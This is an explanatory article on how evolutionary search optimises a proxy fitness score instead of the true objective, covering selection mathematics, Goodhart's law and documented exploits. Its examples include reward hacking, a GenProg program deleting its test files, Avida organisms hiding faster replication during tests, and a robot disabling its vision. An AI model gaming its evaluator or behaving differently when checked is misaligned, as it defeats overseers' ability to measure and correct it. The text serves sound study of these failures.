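# Misspecified Fitness and Costly True Objectives in Evolutionary Computation

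## How evolutionary search works and where the fitness function stands in for the goal

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods modelled on natural selection. A computer generates many candidate solutions, scores them, and breeds new candidates from the ones that scored well. Engineers use it when they can recognise a good solution but cannot derive one. *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* (Eiben and Smith, 2015) describes the idea as being as old as the computer. Separate versions developed in the 1970s and 1980s and merged in the 1990s. An evolved antenna on NASA's ST5 spacecraft was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

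Evolutionary search depends on the fitness score, which only approximates what the designer wants. A candidate can therefore score very well and still be useless or harmful for the designer's purpose.

### The evolutionary loop

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. An evolutionary search produces the robot's controller, the program that turns sensor readings into movements. Suppose the search scores each controller by how much dirt the robot collects.

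The search begins with a population of, say, 200 controllers with random settings, most of which do nothing useful. The computer runs each one in a trial, weighs the dirt, and records the result as that controller's fitness. Then it selects parents. *The Basics*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, lists the usual methods. Truncation selection keeps only a top fraction of the population. Tournament selection takes the best of a small group drawn at random. Roulette-wheel selection gives every candidate some chance of breeding, with better odds for higher fitness, and rank-based selection sets the odds by fitness rank.

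The parents then produce offspring. Mutation makes small random changes to one parent's settings. Crossover combines the settings of two parents. In single-point crossover, a child takes the first parent's settings up to a random point and the second parent's settings after it. The offspring replace some or all of the old population, and the computer evaluates them. Many designers also copy the best-scoring candidates unchanged into the next generation, a practice called elitism, so that the best candidates found so far are not lost. The loop stops after a fixed number of generations or once a candidate reaches a required score.

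Eiben and Smith point out that only two parts of an evolutionary algorithm depend on the problem: the encoding, which turns stored data into a working candidate, and the fitness function, which turns the candidate's measured performance into a score. Selection uses only this score, not the state of the office, so a controller that collects 40 grams by sweeping the carpet has the same chance of becoming a parent as one that collects 40 grams by tipping over a plant pot and vacuuming up the soil.

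This indifference is also much of the method's appeal. The designer needs a way to grade results but doesn't need a theory of how to get them. Eiben and Smith count it among the strengths of evolutionary algorithms that they can produce unexpected solutions, because the search is free of the designer's preconceptions. Expert antenna designers probably would not have drawn many of the shapes that the ST5 search tried. But the search also lacks assumptions that the designer takes for granted, such as that the soil belongs in the pot.

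### The main variants

Evolutionary algorithms differ mostly in what they breed and what they keep. Genetic algorithms, which John Holland introduced in the 1970s, breed strings of genes such as bits or numbers. Genetic programming breeds programs or other tree-shaped structures. *Decision Tree Induction Through LLMs via Semantically-Aware Evolution* (2025) describes the basic aim of genetic programming as evolving trees that maximise a fitness function. Evolution strategies, a term that goes back to Ingo Rechenberg, breed lists of real numbers, mainly by adding normally distributed noise to the best ones. Neuroevolution breeds neural networks by changing their connection weights, structure or both.

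Quality-diversity search keeps the best candidate for each of many kinds of behaviour, whereas an ordinary search converges on a few similar candidates. MAP-Elites, a common form, stores its candidates in a grid. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes one such grid for programs, with ten bins on each of three dimensions: performance, diversity and complexity.

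In the newest branch of evolutionary search, a large language model makes the mutations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, AlphaEvolve from Google DeepMind. The language model receives some of the better programs in the population and writes altered versions of them. A separate piece of code, usually supplied by the user, runs each new program and gives it a numerical score. The mutations are informed edits instead of random changes, but the rest of the loop is the same, and Georgiev and colleagues call the user's scoring code the "fitness function". *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) calls systems of this type evolutionary coding agents. It cautions that a high final score can reflect a new algorithm, a retuned old one, or overfitting to the evaluator,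 where a program does well on the tests used in the search but not on other cases of the same task.

### True objective, proxy and evaluator

The true objective is what the designer wants from a solution, whether or not anyone can measure it. In the example, the owner wants the office clean and undamaged, but the fitness function measures the weight of dirt in the robot's container. Any score that drives selection in place of the true objective is a proxy. The weight of dirt is one proxy for a clean office, and a person's quick glance around the room, which Lehman also considers, is another.

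The evaluator consists of the fitness function, the test room or simulator, the sensors, the scale and the code that connects them, which together produce the score. It helps to distinguish the fitness function from the rest of the evaluator because either can be faulty when the other is sound. For example, rewarding the removal of dirt from the carpet might be a reasonable rule, but a scale that sticks at its maximum reading would still fill the population with worthless controllers.

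Fitness can differ from the goal in office software as well as in robots, where the difference is easier to see. Lehman discusses a credit-scoring model evolved on past loans, with accuracy on those records as its fitness. The lender's objective is to allocate loans efficiently and within legal and moral norms, but a model can gain accuracy by relying on a borrower's race. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although some can do far more damage than others.

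Designers generally choose bad proxies because a simple measure seems to capture what matters, not because they are careless. The measure often does capture it for the mediocre candidates they have in mind when choosing it. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) conclude that experimenters often overestimate how accurately a number reflects the success they want.

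### A wrong score and an unaffordable measurement

Suppose the owner could weigh the collected dirt with perfect accuracy, for free, as often as necessary. The robot that vacuums up potting soil would still outrank one that cleans the carpet and leaves the plant alone. This fitness function is misspecified, meaning that it ranks candidates wrongly even under perfect measurement. Someone has to rewrite the function, because more trials and better scales would not correct the ranking.

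The second problem is one of cost. A much better measurement may exist, and the designer may know exactly what it is, but the search needs it too many times. In Lehman's example, the accurate test is to check by hand how dirty the carpet is before and after the robot has worked on it. Say that this check, with a look around for breakages, takes an inspector 30 minutes. A search with 200 candidates over 500 generations needs

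200 × 500 = 100,000 evaluations,

and at half an hour each they take 50,000 hours, or about 5.7 years without a break. A hundred robots in a hundred identical offices would finish in three weeks, but the inspectors would still put in 50,000 hours between them. A simulated trial that takes five seconds would get through the same search in under six days on one computer.

The designer therefore selects on something easier to measure, such as performance in a simulated trial, the weight of the dirt, or the output of a surrogate, which is a model, usually a learned one, that predicts the result of the more demanding test. The careful inspection becomes the ground-truth evaluation, meaning the best available measure of the true objective, and only a few candidates receive it.

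The time and computation needed for evaluation limit real systems as well. According to a comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce, FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed evaluations that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor, and it drew millions of samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve produces better mutations and needs only thousands of samples, so its evaluations can run for hours on many machines at once. Many objectives, such as how a building's occupants feel about a robot after a year, still take too much time or computation for any search of this kind to evaluate.

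In practice, one problem often causes the other. A designer who cannot afford the inspection substitutes a cheaper score, which turns out to be misspecified. It still matters which problem came first, because the remedies differ. More money and a cleverer use of inspections help when the inspection is sound, but they do little if the inspector tests only the carpet and never looks at the shelf where the vase used to stand. "Ground truth" means the best measurement available, and that measurement can be misspecified too.

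### From *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to evolution

Lehman took the cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper deals mainly with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and it sorts the problems by cause. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may know the right one, or have a way to check it, but lack the resources to do so often. The objective may also be right, with the trouble coming from the learning process. Lehman kept the five problems and the robot, but assumed that evolution had produced the controller and replaced the reward with a fitness function.

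Negative side effects occur when the fitness function correctly rewards a narrow goal but does not penalise damage done along the way. A robot cleaning a carpet, for example, breaks a vase that stands on its shortest route. Reward hacking occurs when the search maximises fitness without achieving the goal. A robot that earns a point for each mess it cleans can make new messes and clean those. In another version, from Amodei and colleagues, the score depends on the messes the robot sees, and the robot disables its own vision. This is tampering, because the robot changes the inputs to the scoring process and leaves the task undone.

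Scalable oversight is the problem of combining easily computed proxy scores with occasional, more demanding evaluations so that the resulting robot behaves well. Each proxy can fail in its own way. For example, a robot judged only by a quick glance can push the dirt under a rug. The remaining two problems are safe exploration, which concerns harm that candidates do during the search, and distributional shift, which concerns situations that training did not include.

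Whether a behavior counts as a side effect or as reward hacking depends on how broadly one states the goal. The robot that broke the vase succeeded with a side effect if the goal was a clean carpet, but failed if the goal was a clean and undamaged office. The word "exploit" covers both cases when it means any candidate that scores highly in a way that fails the true objective.

Misspecified fitness seems to be a research problem with shared causes, not just a matter of experimenters writing poor functions. Lehman accepts that a broken vase can count as the researcher's failure to express the right function, but he thinks it unrealistic to anticipate and code in every fragile object and every way of damaging it. Amodei and colleagues make a similar argument about reward hacking, pointing to causes that recur across designers and tasks, such as sensors that show only part of the situation.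 Lehman also gives an example from outside computing, in which a French colonial programme in Hanoi paid people for rat tails in order to exterminate the rats, and people began to farm rats. Still, some mistakes are avoidable, and many individual failures end once somebody patches the score.

For reinforcement learning, Amodei and colleagues proposed handling expensive objectives by training an agent that sees its reward for only a small part of its experience and learns when to request more. Evolutionary algorithms normally give each candidate one score for a whole trial, so they have no moment-by-moment rewards to withhold. Lehman doubts that the proposal transfers easily to evolution, and suggests instead using a learned predictor to assign fitness based on what a robot senses and does.

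### Why the failures seldom reach print

Lehman writes that nearly everyone who practises evolutionary computation has seen an intuitive fitness function produce absurd results, but the research literature contains few reports of it. He says this is partly because experimenters fix these failures before they publish, and tend to regard them as personal errors with no scientific content. An experimenter tries a first fitness function, finds that the highest-scoring solutions exploit it, and patches it. The patch may open another loophole, which has to be patched too.

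The other part of the explanation is that most evolutionary robotics takes place in sparse simulations, such as an enclosure with walls, a wheeled robot and a light switch. A robot cannot break a vase there because the simulation doesn't include one. When researchers move a controller to a physical robot, they usually arrange the real room to resemble the simulated one and supervise closely, often for a single demonstration. Researchers are also unlikely to pursue or publish work on tasks that lack a workable proxy that is easy to evaluate, so those tasks tend to drop out even earlier.

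Lehman argues from experience and gives no counts. The 2018 collection partly supports him. Its organisers sent a call for surprising stories to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, many of which had circulated only by word of mouth. This shows that some cases go unpublished, but not what share of experiments go wrong, because people did not submit the uneventful ones.

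Researchers also revise their fitness functions in current work with language models. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve to create more than 2,300 experiments over three months. In earlier internal tests, neither the user's first description of a problem nor the setup that an assistant generated from it was always fully correct, and some candidates raised their scores without real progress. The developers responded by adding a trial run and a critique agent that checks each setup for known forms of reward hacking before the compute-intensive search begins. Bäuerle and colleagues describe this revision of goals and scores openly and treat it as a normal part of research, but a mathematician who publishes only the final construction has no particular reason to mention earlier versions of the evaluator.

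## What selection on an approximate score does to the true objective

Anecdotes show that selection on a proxy can go wrong, but the mathematics of selection can help predict when. The method is to treat the true objective as another trait of the candidates and track its average while selection acts on the score, much as a breeder who selects cows for size might record their milk yield.

### The Price equation

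George Price, who worked on natural selection in London around 1970, found an exact expression for the change in the average of any trait over one generation. With the true objective as the trait, it is

ΔḠ = Cov(w, G)/w̄ + E(w ΔG)/w̄.

G is a candidate's true value, such as how clean and undamaged the office is after the robot's trial. Ḡ is the average of G over the population, and ΔḠ is the change in that average. A candidate leaves w offspring, and w̄ is the average of w. Biologists call w fitness, but it is a count of offspring, not the score a fitness function produces. Cov(w, G), the covariance, is the average of w × G minus the average of w times the average of G, and it is positive when better candidates leave more offspring. ΔG is the average true value of a candidate's offspring minus the candidate's own true value, and E means an average over all the parents.

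Frank (2012) derives this in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Each parent counts once for every child, so the average true value of the offspring is E(w(G + ΔG))/w̄. Subtracting the parents' average, Ḡ, gives the change in average true value, Cov(w, G)/w̄ + E(w ΔG)/w̄, because E(wG)/w̄ − Ḡ = Cov(w, G)/w̄. The first term is the effect of selection. The second covers everything that makes offspring differ from their parents, which in an evolutionary algorithm means mutation and crossover (*Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization*, 2013).

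Suppose four controllers have true values of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the two with the highest approximate scores leave two exact copies each, and the others leave none. If the top scorers have true values of 6 and 8, the covariance between true value and number of copies is 2, and the average true value rises from 5 to 7. If they have true values of 2 and 8, the covariance is 0 and the average stays at 5, even though the best controller was copied.

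The score affects the true objective only by influencing which candidates reproduce, and it does not appear in the equation. A rising score is therefore evidence of progress on the true objective only if the high-scoring candidates are also better on that objective.

Some biologists dismiss the equation as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity, but defends it as a way to separate selection from everything else. He also accepts that the equation alone does not contain enough information to follow a population through many generations. It does not determine how the covariance will change, so a designer who finds a favorable covariance in generation 1 can infer little about generation 50.

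### How fast the true objective responds

A simpler formula follows from the first term. Let M be the score, σ_M and σ_G the standard deviations of the score and the true value, and ρ the correlation between them. The selection intensity, I, measures how strict selection is. Cantú-Paz, in *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps*, defines it as the rise in the average score that selection produces, divided by σ_M.

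If all the selected parents leave the same number of offspring, the selection term is just the average true value of the parents minus that of the whole population. Assume that true value follows score along a straight line. A candidate whose score is k standard deviations above average then has, on average, a true value ρk standard deviations above average. The parents score I standard deviations above average, so the change in the average true value, before mutation and crossover, is

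R = I × ρ × σ_G.

For normally distributed scores, Cantú-Paz's formula gives a selection intensity of 1.40 when the top 20% breed, compared with 0.56 for tournaments of two. The table gives the change in one generation, in standard deviations, at three correlations.

| Correlation between score and true value | Change in average score | Change in average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +1.40 | +0.98 |
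| 0.1 | +1.40 | +0.14 |
| −0.3 | +1.40 | −0.42 |

If a search spent five generations at each correlation and the spread of the candidates stayed the same, the score would rise steadily by a total of 21 standard deviations. The true value would rise by 4.9, then by 0.7, and then fall by 2.1. Someone watching only the score would not see the slowdown or the decline. The final population would be 3.5 standard deviations better in true value than the first, but worse than the population five generations earlier.

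Selection is one of several reasons the correlation between score and true value falls during a search. If the two are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7 in the whole population, the correlation among the top 20% of scorers is only about 0.42. These candidates have similar scores, so most of the remaining differences in their true value are not reflected in the score. Mutation and crossover spread the scores out again, but the new differences in score need not correspond to differences in true value.

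Selection can also weaken because the candidates' true values become similar. The score is M = G + X, where G is the true value and X is the error. If G and X are independent and have equal standard deviations, the correlation between M and G is 0.71. Once nearly every controller cleans the carpet well, σ_G may fall to a tenth of σ_X, which lowers the correlation to 0.10. Because both the correlation and σ_G have shrunk, the response to selection drops to about a seventieth of what it was.

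However, independent error cannot make the correlation negative. The covariance of the score and the true value G is Var(G) + Cov(X, G), where X is the error. It is negative only if candidates with higher X are so much worse that Cov(X, G) is below −Var(G). This requires a trade-off between the score and the true value. For example, once the carpet is clean, a robot can collect more dirt only by getting it from somewhere else, such as the plant pot, so every extra gram means a dirtier office.

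A weak positive correlation may not be enough either, because mutations usually make a good controller worse, an effect captured by the second term in the Price equation. If mutations lower both the average score and the average true value by 0.3 standard deviations per generation, selection more than makes up the loss in the score, with a gain of 1.40. At a correlation of 0.1, however, it raises the true value by only 0.14, so the true value falls by a net 0.16 per generation. *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (Altenberg, 1995) points out that interpretations of the schema theorem, the best-known theorem about genetic algorithms, relied on a related assumption, that the fitness of parents and offspring is correlated. Without that correlation, choosing good parents achieves little.

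### The winner's curse

At the end of a search, the designer usually takes the candidate with the highest score, and that score is probably too high. Some error in the score is enough to cause this effect, known as the winner's curse, even without a trade-off or a flaw in the search.

Suppose again that M = G + X, where G and X are independent and both standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Variances of independent quantities add, so the score M has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the highest score among 1,000 candidates averages about 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58.

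True value and error contribute to that score in proportion to their variances:

E(G | M) = M × σ_G²/(σ_G² + σ_X²) = 4.58 × 1/2 = 2.29.

E(G | M) is the average true value of candidates with score M, and σ_X is the standard deviation of the error. The winner is worth 2.29 on average, half its score of 4.58 but still better than a candidate picked at random, which would be worth 0 on average. The candidate with the highest true value among the 1,000 would be worth 3.24, but the designer cannot identify it from the scores.

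A larger search increases both the winner's true value and the amount by which its score overestimates that value. The best of a million candidates scores about 6.88 and has a true value of about 3.44, so the true value and the overestimate have each grown from about 2.29 to about 3.44.

The effect of the error depends on its source. If X is luck, such as a trial that happened to start near a pile of dust, a second trial of the winner gives 2.29 on average and exposes the mistake. The offspring do not inherit the luck, although elitism can keep a lucky candidate in the population until it is retested. If X comes from a misspecified fitness function, a second trial gives 4.58 again, and the offspring inherit the traits that earned the extra points. With equal variances and the top 20% breeding, the first generation of selection raises the average true value and the average error by 0.99 each,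 and the next generation adds to both.

### How a rare exploit takes over

The formulas above describe populations in which candidates differ by degrees, but an exploit can be a single mutant that behaves in a way no earlier candidate did.

If one mutant in 100,000 tips over the plant pot, a designer who watches 100 random mutants has a 0.1% chance of seeing it happen. The probability that N evaluations all miss it is (1 − 1/100,000)^N, or about e^(−N/100,000). The office search described earlier, which used 100,000 evaluations, would therefore have a 63% chance of finding the exploit. With a million evaluations, the chance would be 99.995%, and the search would find the exploit about ten times on average. A correlation measured in the first generation would not reveal the exploit, because no mutant in that generation had used it yet.

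Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, calculated how quickly the best candidate then spreads if selection acts alone. In a tournament of size s, a candidate without the exploit wins only if all s contestants lack it. So if a fraction Q of the population lacks the exploit now, a fraction Q^s lacks it in the next generation. Starting from one copy in a population of n, the takeover time, when all but one of the candidates are copies, is approximately

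t* = (ln n + ln(ln n))/ln s,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For tournaments of two in a population of 200, this is (5.30 + 1.67)/0.69, or about ten generations. The exploit has about two copies after one generation, 30 after five, 95 after seven and 199 after ten. Tournaments of four would halve the time.

Tournaments use only the order of the scores, so the exploit spreads equally fast whether it scores 1% more than the other candidates or ten times as much. Under roulette-wheel selection, it spreads faster when its margin is larger. Goldberg and Deb's solution for that method implies that an exploit takes over in about five generations if it scores ten times as much as every other candidate, but in more than a thousand if it scores 1% more.

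These are expected values for a population in which nothing new appears. Goldberg and Deb caution that real genetic algorithms do not find the best solution in the same time, because they also have to assemble it. An exploit that already exists needs no assembly, but mutation and crossover can damage its copies. A rare exploit can also disappear by chance. If the algorithm draws every contestant at random from the whole population, a single copy has about a 13% chance of entering no tournament in its first generation. Elitism removes that risk, and even without it, a search that finds the exploit ten times gets several more chances.

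### Goodhart's law and candidates without goals

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Writers in many fields now use "Goodhart's law" for any failure of a measure that is being optimised. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of such failure and mentions evolutionary selection as an important kind of selection pressure.

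Regressional Goodhart, or the winner's curse, is the effect where selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call this unavoidable with any inexact measure. In their simple model, where the error is normally distributed, stricter selection still improves performance on the goal, but by less than the proxy suggests.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves the candidates into a region where the relationship between score and goal no longer holds. The designer may have used an approximation that was accurate enough only for ordinary candidates, such as a straight line where the true relationship curves. Or the relationship itself may change at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. For the office robot, weight of dirt is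 a fair measure of cleaning only up to the amount that was on the carpet. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation, and considers extremal failures harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

In causal Goodhart, someone's intervention in the system breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, a teacher who alters test scores changes the measure without teaching students anything. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve this category for interventions by the person in charge, whom they call the regulator. Selecting among existing states using a wrong causal theory makes regressional or extremal failures worse, but they don't count it as causal Goodhart.

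Evolution blurs this boundary because it creates new candidates as well as choosing among existing ones. Suppose good cleaners tend to move smoothly because accurate sensing produces both traits, and the designer adds points for smooth movement. Mutation can then produce a robot that moves smoothly but senses nothing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss a similar case in language models, where a learned score might favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. They expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

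The adversarial form requires an agent with its own goals. In one version, the agent knows which measure the regulator will select on and exploits that knowledge. In another, the regulator pays people according to a measure and they raise it in unintended ways, as people in Hanoi did when they farmed rats to collect a bounty.

Adversarial Goodhart, as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, is the only one of the four forms that requires a candidate with goals. The other three can occur in a population of number strings. The robot that disables its own vision need not represent the score, the designer or the mess. A mutation disabled the camera, the score went up, and the controller left more offspring. Gao and colleagues define adversarial Goodhart more loosely, as the system under training actively manipulating the proxy, so they might count the blind robot. The disagreement is about the label,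 since the mutation and the selection are the same under either definition.

Goals make a practical difference once a designer audits the winners. An agent that knows about an audit can behave well during it, whereas ordinary selection cannot breed candidates to pass an audit whose results never affect which ones reproduce. A candidate may still pass by accident. The distinction is less clear if the candidates are capable planners, or if the system that writes the mutations understands how the evaluator works.

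### Why heavy-tailed error is worse

The winner's curse was mild because the error was normally distributed, so extreme values were very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. An evaluator with a numerical bug that occasionally turns a score of 40 into 40 million has error of roughly this kind.

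How a candidate reaches a very high score depends on the distribution of the error. Suppose true values are standard normal and a candidate scores 10. If the error is also standard normal, a true value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 10. Two fairly large values are more likely here than one very large value, so high scorers are usually good candidates. If instead the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1, a true value of 0 with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as a true value of 5 with an error of 5.

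*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves what happens in the limit, mainly for language models trained on human feedback. Two of its theorems cover a simpler procedure that keeps everything scoring above a threshold t, as truncation selection does. Both theorems assume that true value and error are independent.

In the first case, the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter than that of the error. As the threshold t rises, the average true value of the candidates above it approaches the average of the whole population. Extremely strict selection then does no better than choosing at random, even though the selected candidates have very high scores. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

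The second theorem assumes that the error has a tail so light that, as t grows, the probability of the error exceeding t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the probability of it exceeding t. Normal error meets this condition. If the true value has no upper limit, its average among candidates scoring above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the true value has a maximum, as the cleanliness of an office does, the average would approach that maximum instead.

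The first theorem also implies that the average true value peaks at a moderate selection threshold when the score is positively correlated with true value. With no threshold, the average is that of the population, and with an extreme threshold it returns to nearly the same level. Too much selection can therefore undo earlier gains even when true value and error are independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at correlations. They find only a very weak Goodhart effect when the error is normally distributed. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

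Independence is a strong assumption, and light tails do not help much without it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is standard normal and the evaluator measures exceptional candidates perfectly, but adds normal error with mean 0 and variance 4 to mediocre ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. The error is light-tailed and unbiased at every true value, yet the very highest scores belong almost entirely to mediocre candidates, because a large error is much less rare than an outstanding candidate. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value of the selected candidates approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, since candidates at the top of the mediocre range need the least error to pass, but the average still levels off however strict selection becomes.

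Dependence between the error and the true value may matter more in practice than heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are learned scores for text, and found distributions that looked light-tailed. A search for text with unusually high scores found only modest values. But Gao and colleagues had found that optimising against such models for long enough lowers true performance, which independent light-tailed error would not do. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the error and the true value are related. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) aims to formalise the problem without assuming independence. These measurements don't cover simulators or test suites, where a single bug can produce scores far outside the usual range.

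A common remedy is to bound the score. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe in their setting but can itself be a misspecification. For example, a trading program whose profits and losses count only up to a limit gets no extra reward for gains beyond it and no extra penalty for losses beyond it. In evolutionary algorithms, squeezing the scores into a fixed range without changing their order has no effect on truncation or tournament selection, which use only the order. A hard cap does affect selection, because a candidate that reaches the cap without exploiting errors in the score ties with one that exploits them.

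### When more selection still helps

Further selection on a proxy is worthwhile as long as the current candidates that score higher are also better on the true objective, by enough to outweigh the damage from mutation. The correlation between proxy and true objective over all possible candidates, or over the first generation, predicts this poorly. With independent normal error, the benefit never disappears, but each further gain takes many more candidates. With heavy-tailed error, or a trade-off between the proxy and the true objective, the search should stop at some point.

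Lehman mentions that algorithms that satisfice, or look for a good enough result instead of the highest possible one, might protect against side effects. The mathematics only partly supports this. A moderate threshold avoids the extremes, but one set too high leads to catastrophic Goodhart, as any other strict selection does. The designer can't tell from the score alone which thresholds are too high, and so has to measure the true objective for at least some candidates.

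Such measurements also take time away from the search. In the office example an inspection took 30 minutes and a simulated trial five seconds, so 1,000 inspections take as long as 360,000 trials. Suppose the inspections are perfect and the trials have independent normal error as large as the variation in true value. The best of 1,000 inspected controllers is then worth 3.24 on average, and the top scorer of 360,000 simulated ones about 3.29. But an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 candidates would turn up three or four times in the simulated trials. The 1,000 inspections would have a 1% chance of including it, and would give it a low score if they did.

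## Exploits: high fitness without the intended result

An exploit is a candidate that scores highly without meeting the true objective. A controller that fails the task and scores poorly is just a bad candidate, and selection removes it. Unlike a lucky candidate, an exploit tends to keep its high score across repeated trials.

The definition does not specify how badly a candidate must do to count as failing. For reinforcement learning, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that reward hacking occurs when optimising for a proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than a base policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In one traffic simulation, autonomous vehicles raised the average speed by blocking a highway's on-ramps. Cars already on the highway moved freely, while those on the ramps did not move. This counts as hacking because the base policy, typical human driving, earns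 more true reward.

How bad an exploit is depends on the baseline it is compared with. A simulated creature that falls over instead of walking does no worse than the random creatures of the first generation, which cannot walk either, but it does much worse than a walker designed by hand. For an engineering project, the natural baseline is whatever the designer would have used without the search.

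### What a candidate can exploit

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect surprising results from several fields of AI and group the exploits by whether the reward or the environment was flawed. They call the line between the two groups fuzzy, and in one case the category depends on how the researchers fixed the problem. Agents in a benchmark based on StarCraft II left the area where the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in computer player, which was fairly good, took over and fought their battles. The researchers changed the area's boundary, so the case counts as a flaw in the environment. If they had penalised the agents for leaving, it would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

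This makes the category depend on which repair happened to be convenient. It is more informative to ask which part of the evaluator did not work as the designer believed: the scoring rule, the simulator, the process that compares and records results, or the test conditions.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that exploited their fitness function. Their bodies, made of connected blocks, evolved together with the neural networks that moved their joints, in a simulation with gravity and friction. A creature's fitness for walking was its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the first successful creatures were tall and rigid, and they fell over instead of walking. Some somersaulted as they landed, which kept them moving a little longer.

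Taller bodies had higher fitness because they moved farther when they fell. When a thin tower 4 metres tall tips over around its foot, its middle goes from 2 metres above the foot to 2 metres beside it. Over ten seconds, that is an average of 0.2 metres per second, and a tower twice as tall averages twice the speed. One mutation that lengthens a block raises fitness immediately, whereas walking requires several limbs and a network that coordinates them. The simulator handled the fall correctly and the velocity was accurate, but the fitness rule treated any forward motion as locomotion. Sims stopped the exploit by letting each body settle before measuring its movement. This repair changed the trial rather than the formula, so classifying exploits by their repairs would list the best-known bad fitness function as a fault in the environment.

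Robert Feldt's 1997 aircraft-braking programs exploited the simulator. An aircraft landing on a carrier hooks a cable attached to two drums, and Feldt wanted software that would adjust the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft quickly but smoothly. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, though Feldt had expected the search to take many generations. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the physics simulation.

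The programs produced forces so large that the calculation overflowed, meaning that a number was too big for the memory reserved for it. A 16-bit counter, for example, runs up to 65,535, and adding one more returns it to 0. Feldt's simulator sometimes turned an enormous force into zero, which meant no stress and a perfect score. Rewarding low stress was sensible, and these programs would have scored very badly with correct arithmetic. Candidates can similarly exploit errors in a learned model that replaces a simulator.

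A third case comes from GenProg, an automated program repair system that evolves fixes for faulty software. In one set of experiments, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the text files when it ran, and with nothing to compare against, the test function gave perfect fitness to that candidate and all its peers.

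Deleting the target files was tampering. It raised every program's score at once, whereas other exploits have to spread over several generations. The program that deleted the files gained no advantage over its peers, and discarding that program would not have brought the files back. Selection could not distinguish good programs from bad ones until someone restored the targets.

The organisms that "played dead" exploited the conditions of the test. They lived in Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for space. Programs that perform certain tasks with numbers run faster and so replicate faster. Charles Ofria wanted to separate the benefit of those tasks from the benefit of withstanding mutations, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment,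 and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise.

Ofria had been supplying the same inputs in every test. Organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so the test did not register their speed. In the normal environment they received other inputs and replicated faster than their ancestors. Lehman and colleagues connect the episode with the research behind *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (Wilke, Wang and Ofria, 2001). In an earlier account in *Discover* (2005), based on an interview with Ofria, the organisms stop processing numbers during the test, not replicating, which would also have hidden a gain in speed.

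Selection alone can produce this response, because the system killed mutants that ran fast on the test inputs and spared those that ran fast only on other inputs. Although Ofria's test resembled an audit, it was part of selection and so favored organisms that passed it. Physical surroundings can also provide exploits. In Dharna and colleagues' collection, one evolved circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

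### Side effects, local optima and welcome inventions

A candidate with a harmful side effect may also count as an exploit. Unlike a creature that falls over, which would not move without the fall, it can still be a useful solution once the side effect is removed.

Dharna and colleagues give an example from a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. A controller trained by reinforcement learning held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the reactor's physicists had not thought possible. It relied partly on coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine, and the physicists asked the team not to use that controller again. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it still controlled the plasma, which showed that the strain was a side effect and not necessary for the task.

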